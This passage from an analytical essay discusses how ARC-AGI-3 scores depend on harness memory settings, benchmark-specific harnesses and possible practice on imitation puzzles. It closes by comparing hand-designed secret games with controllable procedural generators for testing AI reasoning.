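In a six-level game, the opening level, which serves as a tutorial, is worth 1/21 of the total. A model could therefore score about 0.5% overall by completing only the tutorial, at the human pace, in one game out of ten. Differences between models with scores this low mean little. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but the foundation's revised paper of April has Opus ahead, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%.

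The two September scores come from the same model on the same kind of test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. A player that has to discover the rules needs to remember what it has already tried, so memory probably explains much of the 37-point difference. The scores at different effort settings also support this explanation. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while with the Provider Adapter it was above 98% at every setting from medium upwards.

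OpenAI had already made this argument for an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with these settings, compared with 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold increase, not the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

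Chollet responded, also in The Decoder's report, by separating general settings from special preparation. He accepts features available to every customer and not developed for the benchmark, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He rejects software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. A trial by the ARC Prize Foundation shows why the distinction matters. Researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and the foundation then ran them on the other public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0% on both. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that suited only the first game.

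The 99.9% score is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra, with this memory, can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game about as efficiently as a capable person, or more so. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Luck and memorised routes are unlikely to explain that, because the games were secret and had different mechanics. The result doesn't extend to every kind of new task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers don't regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds in which nothing happens by chance.

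Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation previewed an early version of the benchmark in summer 2025, and developers can generate as many imitations as they like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and compares the model's result with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in the Witness games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but his test can't show what Anthropic did, and the evidence concerns a different model from the one that scored 99.9%.

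More recent results come from the foundation's annual competition, where teams submit their own systems. In the 2025 round, the winners solved 24% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with the help of generated training data. In December 2026, the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the winning team. The same team came second on ARC-AGI-3, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of third place. Teams build these systems for the competition, so the scores measure what a well-prepared team can achieve with a known format, which is not what Chollet set out to measure.

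### Control or novelty?

The two routes have nearly opposite strengths. With a controllable generator, a tester can change one factor, keep the rest fixed, and find out what caused a failure. ARC-AGI-3 records where in a game an agent gets stuck, but its levels differ in many ways at once. Its clearest finding about a cause, the effect of memory, came from changing the software around the model rather than the games.

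Generators also allow much larger samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for an average over 55 games is about 18 points. The true margin is smaller for a score close to 100%, but an agent that played all 55 games perfectly might still fail in up to 5% of games of the same kind. "The same kind" is also vague here, because a handful of designers thought up the games rather than drawing them at random from a defined collection.

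They are also expensive, whereas a thousand new mazes cost almost nothing to make. Testing each of 135 games with ten people takes at least 1,350 sessions, not counting the games that the foundation sent back for revision. A single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra at its best setting cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the Provider Adapter.

Paying a new designer to write new rules protects against regularities that nobody noticed. A tester with a controllable generator can withhold only the factors that someone thought to include, and everything else stays the same in every level. Someone could check the invented room example for shortcuts and still miss a habit that works in all 100 combinations. A new designer's rules are likely to make some of those habits fail, even if the designer doesn't know they exist.

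This protection is temporary, however, because developers can imitate the format of a test once it is well known, and its designers then have to create a new one. A controlled comparison lasts longer. If an experimenter trains an agent from scratch on 60 combinations, the other 40 are still new to it, no matter how many people have read about the test.

A tester can use both methods. The 2020 Procgen competition came close to this, using four secret games that each had a generator. For a language model, designers could invent secret rules by hand and give each game a few settings, such as the size of the grid, the number of objects and which mechanics occur together. If a model failed, the tester could change one setting and try again. The settings would not add new rule sets, however. A thousand layouts for each of 55 games would give a precise score for every game, but the evidence about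 new rules would still come from only 55 cases.
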